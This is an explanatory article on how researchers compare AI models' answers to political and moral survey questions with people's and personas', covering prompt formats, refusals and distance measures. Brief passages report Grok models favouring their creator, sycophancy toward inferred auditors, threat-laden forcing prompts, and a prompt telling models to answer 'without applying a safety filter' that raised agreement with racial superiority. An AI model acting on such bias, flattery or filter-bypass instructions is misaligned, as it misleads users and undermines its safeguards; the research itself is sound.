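# Comparing AI models' answers to moral and political questions with those of people and personas

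## What is compared when an AI model is asked for its opinion

Since at least 2022, researchers have asked AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, opinion-poll questions and compared their answers with people's. The questions are on contested subjects, such as abortion, gun control or whether to report a friend's crime, so they have no agreed correct answers. Some researchers want to know whether a model leans towards a party or a moral outlook. Others hope to use models in place of survey participants. For both purposes, much of the difficulty is in specifying exactly what is being compared.

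*AI Opinions*, a public demo by CivAI, shows the basic arrangement. CivAI is a US non-profit that has taught people about AI through live software since 2023. The demo asks 20 models ethical, social and political questions, such as how they would have voted in the 2024 US presidential election, whether they support the death penalty, and whether AIs should have rights. Readers give their own answers and see them beside those of the models and of personas, which are roles that a model plays on instruction, such as a judge, a philosopher or a religious leader.

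A journalist ran the demo ten times for The Decoder's January 2026 article *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*. One question asked for the model's favourite person among Mahatma Gandhi and four heads of AI companies: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Nearly every model picked Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, both from Musk's company xAI, picked Musk every time, and the explanation from Grok 4.1 Fast cited Musk's part in creating it. Grok-3, an older xAI model, picked Gandhi.

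Another question described a corrupt government that rigs elections and makes dissidents disappear, after decades of failed peaceful protest. Most models chose to overthrow it and seize power themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, chose to do nothing, but it rejected the question in its explanation, saying that reality would offer more possibilities and that inaction was not an actual recommendation.

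Ten runs by one journalist establish little about these models, most of which now have successors. But the runs do show how much the result depends on the question. A tally would list Claude Sonnet 4.5 as favouring inaction, although its explanation contradicts this. The near-unanimous preference for Gandhi over four technology executives is not very informative, because the models might well have split if the list had included a second moral hero.

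### How a model comes to give an answer

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers use an enormous collection of documents to adjust the program's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of one, about 3.5 English characters for Claude according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. This training stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. If the document is a question, the base model may answer it, or it may write more questions, as though continuing an exam paper.

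To make a base model conversational, developers train it further on dialogues and reinforce the responses they prefer. Often they have people rank alternative responses and train the model towards the higher-ranked ones, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The result is a chat-tuned model, the kind most people use. This training can also change the opinions a model expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early study, compared nine models' answers with US opinion polls. It found that base models' answers were closest to those of moderates with low incomes, while those of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans.

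A prompt is the text a person sends to a model. Companies that build products on a model usually add a system prompt, hidden text that sets the tone, role or rules for the whole conversation. Partly for that reason, a model and the product built on it can behave differently. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo used the interface for software developers to get two models to name candidates for the US midterm elections. The consumer apps refused the same request, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*.

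Chance comes in as well. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every possible next token, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and then it draws one token. This draw is sampling. A setting called temperature, *T*, governs how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates: the software divides each score by *T* before the conversion, as Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, explains. The probability of token *i* is then

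$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives "support" a 70% probability and "oppose" 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes roughly 84 to 16, and at temperature 2 roughly 60 to 40. Near zero, the model answers "support" almost every time, though Anthropic warns that even at zero the same prompt can produce different outputs. Researchers can't always choose the temperature. Pozo Ramos notes that Anthropic's interface rejects any value except 1 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

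A single answer is one sample from the answers a model could give. To learn more, researchers ask the same question many times, or read the model's probabilities for each option if the developer exposes them. Both methods give an opinion distribution, which is the share of answers that falls on each option.

The question often comes from an existing survey, with fixed wording and a list of options. These are frequently in order, from "A great deal" down to "Not at all", and sometimes include a way to decline. Pollsters try to make the wording unambiguous, and they have already asked thousands of people the question, so human answers are available to compare with the model's. A forced-choice format requires the model to pick one of the listed options. If the answer is open-ended, the model may qualify its view, balance several views or refuse to answer, and someone has to classify the text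 afterwards.

### Three tasks that look alike

A prompt about the death penalty can give a model any of three tasks, and reports of the results do not always make clear which one.

A model gives its default answer when the prompt contains only the question, with nothing about a role or the user. CivAI's voting question does not quite meet this condition, because it opens with "You are an American citizen". Even when the prompt assigns no role, the model may already be playing one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which the paper calls the Assistant. On this account, a default answer is the Assistant's answer, and telling the model to be a judge replaces the Assistant with another character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure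 how complete the account is.

Answering as a persona means answering in an assigned role, such as that of a Republican voter or a 70-year-old widow. Predicting a population means estimating how its members would answer, for example what percentage of Republicans would choose each option. A pollster can make such an estimate without taking a side, and in principle a model can too.

Prompts often combine two tasks, answering as a person and predicting that person's answer. A prompt printed in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) first tells the model that it is simulating a survey respondent and must predict how the person described would answer. It then tells the model that it *is* the respondent, asks "What is your answer", and ends by requesting the most likely answer "for this respondent".

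This matters because the tasks give different results. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models dilemmas in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, a colleague, a friend or a relative. The versions differed only in the last question: "Is it right to report it", "Do people report it" or "Do you report it". Every model answered that reporting was right in the great majority of cases, with medians above 90%. The models gave much lower figures when asked what people do, and the figures fell further as the culprit's relationship to the witness became closer. Their answers about what they would do themselves stayed close to their answers about what is right. In one example, o3-mini (an OpenAI model) answered that it is right to report a best friend for burglary, but that people do not do it. A researcher who used the "do you" answers to forecast human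 conduct would therefore expect more people to report their friends than the models predict when asked what people do.

A model's answers differ just as much between playing a group and describing it. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, prompted models with the name of a group, such as Democrats, and measured how far the resulting distribution of answers was from the group's real one. They used total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the two distributions equal. When GPT-4 wrote out the group's percentages, the average distance was 0.229. When the researchers instead read the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to each option as its next token, the distance was 0.550. Spreading the answers evenly over all the options would have given 0.363. A toy experiment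 with a biased coin showed the same pattern. The model could correctly repeat the bias stated in the prompt, but its probabilities for the next toss were far from that bias.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found that the two methods can produce different top answers. They had three models answer the World Values Survey, an international poll, as typical members of 66 countries and regions. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest percentage in the model's written estimate was not the one the model was most likely to choose when answering directly. Neither method was clearly better at identifying the option most popular with real respondents. The written estimates matched the spread of opinion better, because the models' direct answers were concentrated on one or two options and people's were not.

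### People, personas and other models

Whatever the task, the answers then need something to stand next to.

Comparing a model with people requires a human reference, which is a particular group's recorded answers. The group might be the whole US public, Democrats, or Egyptians. In CivAI's demo, the reference is a single reader. A reader who picks Gandhi learns that most of the models did too, but not what other people would pick. The choice of reference can determine the result in advance, because a model that answers questions about abortion much as Democrats do must answer them differently from Republicans.

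In a comparison with personas, the same model answers twice, once by default and once in a role. The difference between the answers shows how much the role changes them. Checking whether the role is accurate requires a comparison with people, such as comparing the model's answers as a judge with those of real judges. This distinction is easy to miss when a model's default answers resemble those it gives as a Democrat. The model's portrayal of a Democrat may be a caricature, so the resemblance doesn't establish that the model answers like real Democrats.

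Comparing models with each other needs no human data and can reveal large differences. In the Convovo study, Grok chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). The two models clearly differ under that prompt, but these figures don't show how far either one is from the electorate. Even when models agree, they may not match people, since twenty models may all choose the same option while most people would choose another.

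### Opinion, belief and stance

The people who run these comparisons disagree about what to call what they measure. Santurkar and colleagues write of "LM opinions" throughout, but say in a footnote that "we do not view LMs as having their own opinions". They regard the answers as reflecting the humans who helped make the model. CivAI goes much further and writes of "what AI models believe". It holds that models have their own value systems, but also that they lack "stable or predictable values", because their answers change so much with the assigned role. These two claims are hard to reconcile unless a value system can change with the role, which raises the question of whose values they are.

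Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs to a language model but sensible to attribute them to the characters it simulates, much as readers can discuss what a character in a novel believes without supposing that the book believes anything.

Another approach is to test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its responses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently worded tasks about each of many cases: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, which of two conditions in an experiment would score higher. From some of the responses they inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the unseen responses correctly about 80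 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. The result is evidence against the view that a capable model's answers are incoherent. But each of those cases concerns a matter of fact, and estimating a fact differs from taking a position on capital punishment. Smolin and Wilder also leave open whether a model that is predictable in this way really believes anything.

"Stance" means the position a model's output takes on a contested question, without assuming that the model believes it. Grok 4.1 Fast took a pro-Musk stance in ten runs of one multiple-choice question. This does not mean the model would favour Musk in an essay or in a decision about money.

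CivAI cares about the answers because AI systems already make, or will soon make, decisions with ethical and political content. They play a part in hiring, finance and health care, and will face more such decisions as they act with less supervision. CivAI therefore argues that people need the models' opinions to match their own "closely and reliably". It says this is difficult because developers do not know how to make a model think consistently as they intend, and people have not agreed on what it should think. The argument also assumes that a model's answers to a questionnaire are linked to how it acts when deployed, which is an empirical question.

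Even with that link in place, matching the public is not obviously the right goal. Santurkar and colleagues, who built the OpinionQA dataset to measure the match, advise developers against simply maximising it. A perfect copy of public opinion would include the public's prejudices, and on some questions no model can agree with every group at once. A model that answered questions about the death penalty in exactly the proportions of the American public would also be perfectly representative, but anyone who consulted it about a particular case would get an answer that depended on chance.

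## How an answer is obtained from a model

The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire from 2001, contains the statement "The rich are too highly taxed". A person answers by clicking "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". A language model only produces text, or probabilities for text, so researchers have to write a prompt around the statement, decide which part of the output counts as the answer, and match it to one of the four options. Two teams that make these decisions differently can record opposite stances for the same model.

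The prompt usually contains a question such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition", the statement itself, the options, and often an instruction to choose one.

### Reading the option probabilities

The quickest method is to look up the probabilities that the model gives the option letters A, B, C and D as its next token, without having it write an answer. Suppose these are 2%, 10%, 5% and 1%. The researcher ignores all other tokens and rescales the four figures to add up to 100%, which gives roughly 11, 56, 28 and 6%. The recorded answer is either the most probable option, B ("disagree"), or the whole distribution.

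In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) read answers this way from eight downloadable models in Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. One pass through the model gives a full opinion distribution, with no sampling noise. Models also tend to favour particular letters or positions in a list, so the team averaged over four arrangements of the letters and options.

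The problem is that the rescaled figures in the example describe only the 18% of cases in which the model begins with a letter. In the other 82%, it would begin with something else, such as "Sure" or "As". In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat-tuned models 414 opinion questions from OpinionQA and compared the likeliest first letter with the option chosen in the model's written answer. For the smallest Llama 2 model (from Meta), the two differed in as many as 66% of cases. For the largest Llama 2, the figure was 13%. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, but far from all of it.

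The prompt could further distort the first-token results. By this method, the largest Llama 2 chose C about 85% of the time when the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. The model's written answers to the same prompt were spread much more evenly over the options.

The method made more sense for older models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret, which made ranking the options by probability a reasonable alternative. Llama 2 is now old too, and larger models matched better even then, so the 66% should not be applied to current systems. But many developers of current systems release only some of the probabilities, or none. OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens,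 so it may not return one for every option.

### Written answers, once or many times

Another approach is to let the model write its answer but restrict what it can write. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) asked five models questions on a scale from 0 to 10, with the temperature at 0 and an output limit that left room only for a bare number. Such answers are easy to record and usually the same when the question is repeated, but they don't show how close the choice was. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards "agree" gets the same record as one that leans 99 to 1. Debevc and colleagues also found that lowering the temperature did not reduce the overall variation in results in their larger models. The answers to any one prompt became more uniform but also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so a single deterministic answer can look more stable than it is.

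Asking the same question many times recovers the spread, at a price. With *n* samples, the standard error of a share *p* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model would choose "agree" 70% of the time, ten samples estimate that share with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With 200 samples, the error falls to about 3 points. The estimate also depends on the temperature, because high temperatures flatten the distribution of answers. *Political Plasticity* (2026) asked GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano each question ten times at the highest temperature setting, because it could not read their probabilities. The resulting shares probably understate how strongly the models favour one answer in normal use.

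*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of methods. Ten downloadable models predicted how individual Americans and Germans had answered political surveys, using eight methods and producing 32 million simulated answers. Overall, the predictions matched individuals best when software forced the model to output exactly one of the valid options. Asking the model to write out percentages for all the options best matched the spread of answers in a group.

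Ahnert and colleagues also changed the order and labelling of the options and checked whether the answers stayed the same. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the larger models, kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 with the restricted written choice, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. The low score for first-token probabilities is a good reason to distrust them. But these results don't show which method is best for default answers, because researchers have no survey respondent to check those answers against.

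### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models can generate reasoning before they answer, and developers often let users switch it on or off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five recent models, three times in each setting, and required a yes-or-no verdict. Reasoning changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are noise, since verdicts also varied between identical runs in up to 7% of scenarios. The type of justification the models gave, such as utilitarian or duty-based, changed more often, in 9 to 19% of scenarios.

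"Reasoning on" is also not one condition. In Madur's experiment Claude used 33 reasoning tokens per answer on average, and Qwen3.5 used 2,639.

On political questions, Debevc and colleagues found that Qwen 3's results varied less from prompt to prompt with reasoning on, but also moved left by about a third of a point on the Political Compass's 20-point economic scale. The two modes ran with different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Reasoning also doesn't reliably stop models from picking an answer by its position among the choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured this habit in four small models and found that it became stronger in all four when the models explained themselves first, and reversed direction in one.

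### Free text and its classifiers

Open-ended answers are closer to how people use chatbots, but classifying them introduces further errors. Wang and colleagues found that a program that only searched the text for an option classified 55% of answers correctly, while a model they had trained on hand-labelled examples classified 99% correctly.

Most teams now use a second language model to score the answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to score answers from 0 to 10. The two models' scores correlated at 0.92 with each other but only at 0.74 with a human coder's. Agreement between two judge models is therefore weak evidence that either scores answers as a person would.

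Classification can also be used when the prompt doesn't ask for an opinion. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". This avoids artificial survey questions, but because each model rates its own descriptions, bias in the ratings could be mixed with bias in the descriptions.

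### Röttger and colleagues on the Political Compass

Most researchers treated the answer format as a technicality until 2024, when Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues studied its effects in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. Their case study was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements on the economy, social values, religion, sex and other topics, and no neutral answer option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic scale from left (−10) to right (+10) and a social scale from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (+10).

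They first reviewed the 12 earlier papers that had used the test on language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Only three checked robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt. All 12 tested GPT-3.5, and seven tested no other model.

Röttger and colleagues then gave the test to ten models, including the answer options but no instruction to choose one. Zephyr (a small open model), both versions of GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5 gave no valid answers. The other version of GPT-3.5 gave one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion. But only 6 were outright refusals, while 63 argued both sides and 22 argued one side.

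The models then received four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label". The stronger ones added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and then that the user's grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers, while at least 81% of GPT-3.5's answers were valid. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the threats were added. The number of answers a researcher collected, and the statements they covered, therefore depended on an instruction that many of the earlier papers had not published.

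For the paraphrase test, the team kept the two most compliant models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and reworded only the opening question, in ten ways. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but their positions within it varied. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. These shifts were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the test's own 2020 placements. Across paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B to 14.

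GPT-3.5's economic shift of 1.7 points could come from changes to two answers, so the comparison with Biden and Trump makes it sound more dramatic than it is. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the test's secret scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that only 18 statements affect the economic score, and that changing the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other shifts the score by 1.11 points on average.

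Finally, Röttger and colleagues removed the options and asked the two models to write an opinion on each statement, for example as a blog post. GPT-4 classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels almost perfectly. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Most of these changes moved the models to the right on economic questions and towards the libertarian side on social ones.

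No statement moved in the other direction, from disagreement to agreement. This suggests that much of the difference came from response style, a tendency to agree with listed statements or to disagree in essays, rather than from a change in political views. The free-text format was freer, but its prompts still included an instruction to take "a clear stance".

Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers design tests that resemble the kind of model use they care about, check extensively whether rewording the prompts changes the answers, and limit their claims to the setting they tested.

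### What to do with refusals and hedges

If the model isn't forced to take a side, some of its answers won't, and the researcher has to decide how to treat them. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are left-wing, 10 are right-wing and 60 take no side. Let the score be the number of right-wing answers minus the number of left-wing answers, divided by the number of answers counted, so that −1 is entirely left-wing and +1 is entirely right-wing.

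| Treatment of the 60 answers | Left | Right | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 30 | 10 | – | −0.50 |
| Code them as neutral | 30 | 10 | 60 | −0.20 |
| Ask again until the model chooses (here 20 left, 40 right) | 50 | 50 | – | 0.00 |
| Count them separately | 30 | 10 | – | −0.50, with 60% taking no side |

The same model comes out as clearly left-wing, slightly left-wing or perfectly balanced.

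Dropping answers is harmless only if the missing ones resemble the rest, and they usually don't. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey, left out questions that at least one model refused completely. These included the respondent's own place on the left-right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. Human respondents also skipped these two questions most often, so the procedure removed some of the most sensitive material. Refusals can also vary with the prompt. In one experiment in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt gave it no motivation, while the older Claude 3 Haiku failed only when the prompt pushed it in a partisan direction. Comparing two such conditions therefore partly means comparing different sets of answers.

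Timoneda objects to coding a refusal as neutral, because a model that lays out both positions without choosing one has not taken a middle position. Timoneda therefore reports refusals separately, then checks how much they could matter by scoring each one at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the finding. In the example above, that would put the score anywhere between −0.80 and +0.40. Few findings hold up under such a strict test, although one of Timoneda's on GPT-5.5 and abortion did.

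Refusal rates depend on how a study defines refusal. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of political writing tasks around the Swedish election, a classifier labelled only 0.9% of 146,350 texts as refusals, but it put balanced texts in a "neutral" category. Timoneda counts a balanced answer as a refusal unless the model presents the balance as its own view. Google's Gemma 4 refused every type of user on abortion under this definition.

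### Faulborn and colleagues: another questionnaire, thirty prompts

Röttger and colleagues changed the format but kept the questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, which Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) considered part of the problem in *Only a Little to the Left*. There is little documentation of how the test was developed or tested, and it includes loaded statements and irrelevant ones, such as one about astrology. So the team added items on political leaning from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which social scientists have used for decades. Together with the Compass items, these made 89 statements.

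Each statement came in three versions: the original, a rewording, and a reversal that expressed the opposite political view. Pairing each version with ten different openings gave 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, which produced 88,110 answers, nearly all in free text. The team trained a classifier on 1,320 hand-labelled answers and used it to mark each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

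For the statements on each political side *d*, left or right, let *A* be the number of answers that agree, *D* the number that disagree and *N* the number that are neutral. The bias towards that side, and the overall bias, are

$$B_d = \frac{A_d - D_d}{A_d + D_d + N_d}, \qquad B = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

Suppose a model agrees with left-wing statements 60 times, disagrees 20 times and is neutral 20 times, for a left bias of (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. On right-wing statements it agrees 30 times, disagrees 50 times and is neutral 20 times, for a right bias of −0.2. Its overall score is (−0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.3, which is moderately left. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides and 0 overall, so the formula cancels out a general tendency to agree. Neutral answers pull the score towards zero because they count in the denominator.

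No model was clearly on the right. Faulborn and colleagues could compare chat-tuned models with their base versions in three families, and in all three the chat-tuned models were further left. The base versions scored near zero, with wide uncertainty. GPT-4 was close to the centre and GPT-3.5 was well to the left. Even the most left-leaning models were far from the extreme.

The results also depended on the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey items, and the 11 models ranked similarly but not identically on the two. GPT-3.5's answers also followed the framing of the statements. It agreed both that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support and that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone.

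The opening of the prompt also changed the results. One Llama base model appeared moderately left-wing when asked to "give" its opinion, but far to the right when the prompt began "Please respond to the provided statement." Of the ten openings, the one that required a number from 1 to 5 shifted the results most.

The classifier is a weakness in the design. It was accurate (an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect) only on answers it labelled with high confidence, and the team discarded the rest, about a third of the data. If vague or two-sided answers were harder to label, the remaining answers would make the models look more decided than they were.

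### The same tests on newer models

The study by Debevc and colleagues is the closest to a replication on recent models. They ran the Political Compass in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, option order and other features for each model and setting. The instructions, answer format and language all changed the scores, as they had in 2024. The larger models again leaned left-libertarian on average.

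The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored almost exactly in the centre, but not because its answers were moderate. Exactly half of them on each scale pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as random answering would give, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma 3. Averaging over option orders gives a central score to any model that chooses options by their position. Without the averaging, a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score +4.4 on the social scale and look firmly authoritarian.

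Debevc and colleagues also had the models write an answer first and classify it afterwards. The scores were further left and more libertarian than in the multiple-choice runs, but only 12 prompts per model were strictly comparable between the two. For ordinary chat without reasoning, the shift could have been due to chance.

Several newer models readily pick a side, which is a change since 2024. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Grok, on another political questionnaire. In one pilot, the only missing answers were three refusals by Claude when it had no persona. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 mostly international disputes, and the models almost always took sides. Some questions assume there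 is a side to take, such as which country is justified in the Kashmir dispute. The team used three wordings and recorded the majority stance. On Kashmir, this put eight of the nine models on India's side, though seven of those eight had taken the opposite stance under at least one wording.

### Does a forced choice invent a stance?

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model would not pick a side by default, researchers cannot draw conclusions from the side it picks under pressure. For example, the answers to one of Debevc and colleagues' prompt variants cannot reasonably be called the models' default stance. In that variant, the researchers told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the chat runs without a persona, this instruction raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step answer scale.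 It also moved every model variant towards the authoritarian end.

The reply is that invented answers should vary widely, and these don't. GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the same quadrant when Röttger and colleagues paraphrased the prompt in ten ways. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a left lean in six newer models on three instruments. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), where models voted on real parliamentary motions, rewording changed some of the smaller models' votes but not the overall ideological pattern.

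Agreement between questionnaires is weaker evidence if they all force a choice, because they could share the same distortion, so evidence from free text is more valuable here. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models included in open-ended answers, which they put first and which they developed at length. Every model leaned left-libertarian on all three measures. The size of the lean varied with the measure and was sometimes slight. On economic issues, 52% of Grok 4's responses opened with a left-wing argument, compared with 61% of GPT-4o's.

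The reply therefore holds for a model's average direction over many questions, but much less for its answer to a single question. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on more than a third of the Political Compass statements while staying in one quadrant, so its forced answer on taxing the rich, for example, could easily be a result of how the question was worded. Even the average direction depends on what the questions are about. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that most models leaned left on a Swiss policy questionnaire but voted like moderates on real Swiss referendums.

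## How distance from human opinion is calculated

Once researchers have a model's opinion distribution for a question, they choose a set of human answers to compare it with and a formula for measuring the difference. Either choice can change which model looks most like the public, or which part of the public a model seems to resemble.

### The human reference

Most of the human answers come from a few large surveys. Santurkar and colleagues used the American Trends Panel, about 10,000 US residents whom the Pew Research Center surveys repeatedly. Pew invites people at randomly sampled home addresses, pays them for taking part, and reaches households without internet access by phone or by giving them a tablet. Many researchers use the World Values Survey to compare countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) uses human answers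 from its latest wave, which has more than 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions.

Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, so Pew gives each respondent a weight. Suppose graduates make up 40% of the population but 60% of the respondents. If 70% of graduates and 40% of everyone else support a policy, the raw figure for support is 58%, but weighting each group by its share of the population gives 52%. A researcher who used the raw figure would be comparing the model with a public that has too many graduates.

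The same data provide a reference for each group within the population. Santurkar and colleagues defined OpinionQA's 60 groups by one trait at a time, such as age, income, religion or party. Narrower groups have fewer respondents, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a group of 15 gives a less stable reference than one of 350. If half of the group chooses an option, the standard error of that share is about 13 percentage points with 15 people and 3 points with 350. One precaution is to take the human distributions from the full survey even when prompting models with the profiles of only a small sample, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) does.

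A model's measured distance from human opinion depends on the country used for comparison, because national publics can differ widely. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) cite a question on whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The share choosing the economy was 41% in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia. A model that split its answers evenly would be fairly close to public opinion in the United States and Turkey but far from it in Russia. Durmus and colleagues also acknowledge that a national figure hides disagreement within the country.

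Survey answers can also go out of date. OpinionQA's polls date from 2017 to 2021, and some questions concern Donald Trump's first presidency or the Covid restrictions. If a newer model's answers differ from these, the model may be out of line with the public, or public opinion may have changed. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with people's answers to the same 75 questions in three periods: 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022. Both models were closest to the most recent answers. But the test covered only countries whose answers the models matched about as well as the worldwide average of human answers did, so the result may not hold elsewhere. *ChronoCulture* (2026) names a year in some of its prompts but not in others.

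### The formulas

The agreement score, which Santurkar and colleagues call "alignment", is based on the Wasserstein distance. Imagine the two distributions as piles of answers along a scale. The distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps. For options in order from 1 to *N*, let *F(k)* be the share of answers on option *k* or any earlier option. The agreement score between distributions *p* and *q* is then

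$$A(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_p(k) - F_q(k)\right|$$

Researchers divide the distance for each question by *N* − 1, the greatest possible distance for a question with *N* options, so that every question is on a scale from 0 to 1. They then average the results across questions.

Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because most survey options have an order. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" is closer to the group than one that always answers "Not at all". Total variation distance gives both models the same result because it ignores how far apart the options are. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports both measures.

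The agreement score treats all steps on the scale as equally large, so moving from "agree" to "disagree" counts the same as moving from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". The answer options must also be in order, so Santurkar and colleagues left out refusals and compared them separately. When an option such as "Neither good nor bad" was listed last, they placed it in the middle of the scale.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has no such requirement. It measures how badly one distribution serves as a stand-in for another:

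$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Kullback–Leibler divergence suits questions with unordered options, such as religion, because it ignores the order of the options. Its value depends on the direction of the comparison. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) reports a divergence between American and British answers of 0.07 in one direction and 0.15 in the other. The divergence of *p* from *q* is infinite if *q* gives no probability to an option that has some probability under *p*, which is a practical problem with models that never pick some of the options.

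Jensen–Shannon distance avoids the last two problems by comparing each distribution with their average, *m*:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance between two sets of answers is the same in both directions and, with base-2 logarithms, ranges from 0 to 1. It does not account for the order of the answer options. Durmus and colleagues use one minus this distance as their similarity score.

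The simplest measure is the mean squared difference. The researcher rescales the options to run from 0 to 1, takes the model's average answer and the people's average answer to each question, squares the difference, and averages the squares over the questions. This measure accounts for the order of the options but ignores the spread of the answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has four options, from "A great deal" to "Not at all". The public's answers split 40/30/20/10%, and a model's split 97/3/0/0%. The cumulative shares for the first three options are 40, 70 and 90% for the public and 97, 100 and 100% for the model. The gaps are 0.57, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.97. Dividing by 3 gives 0.32, so the agreement score is about 0.68.

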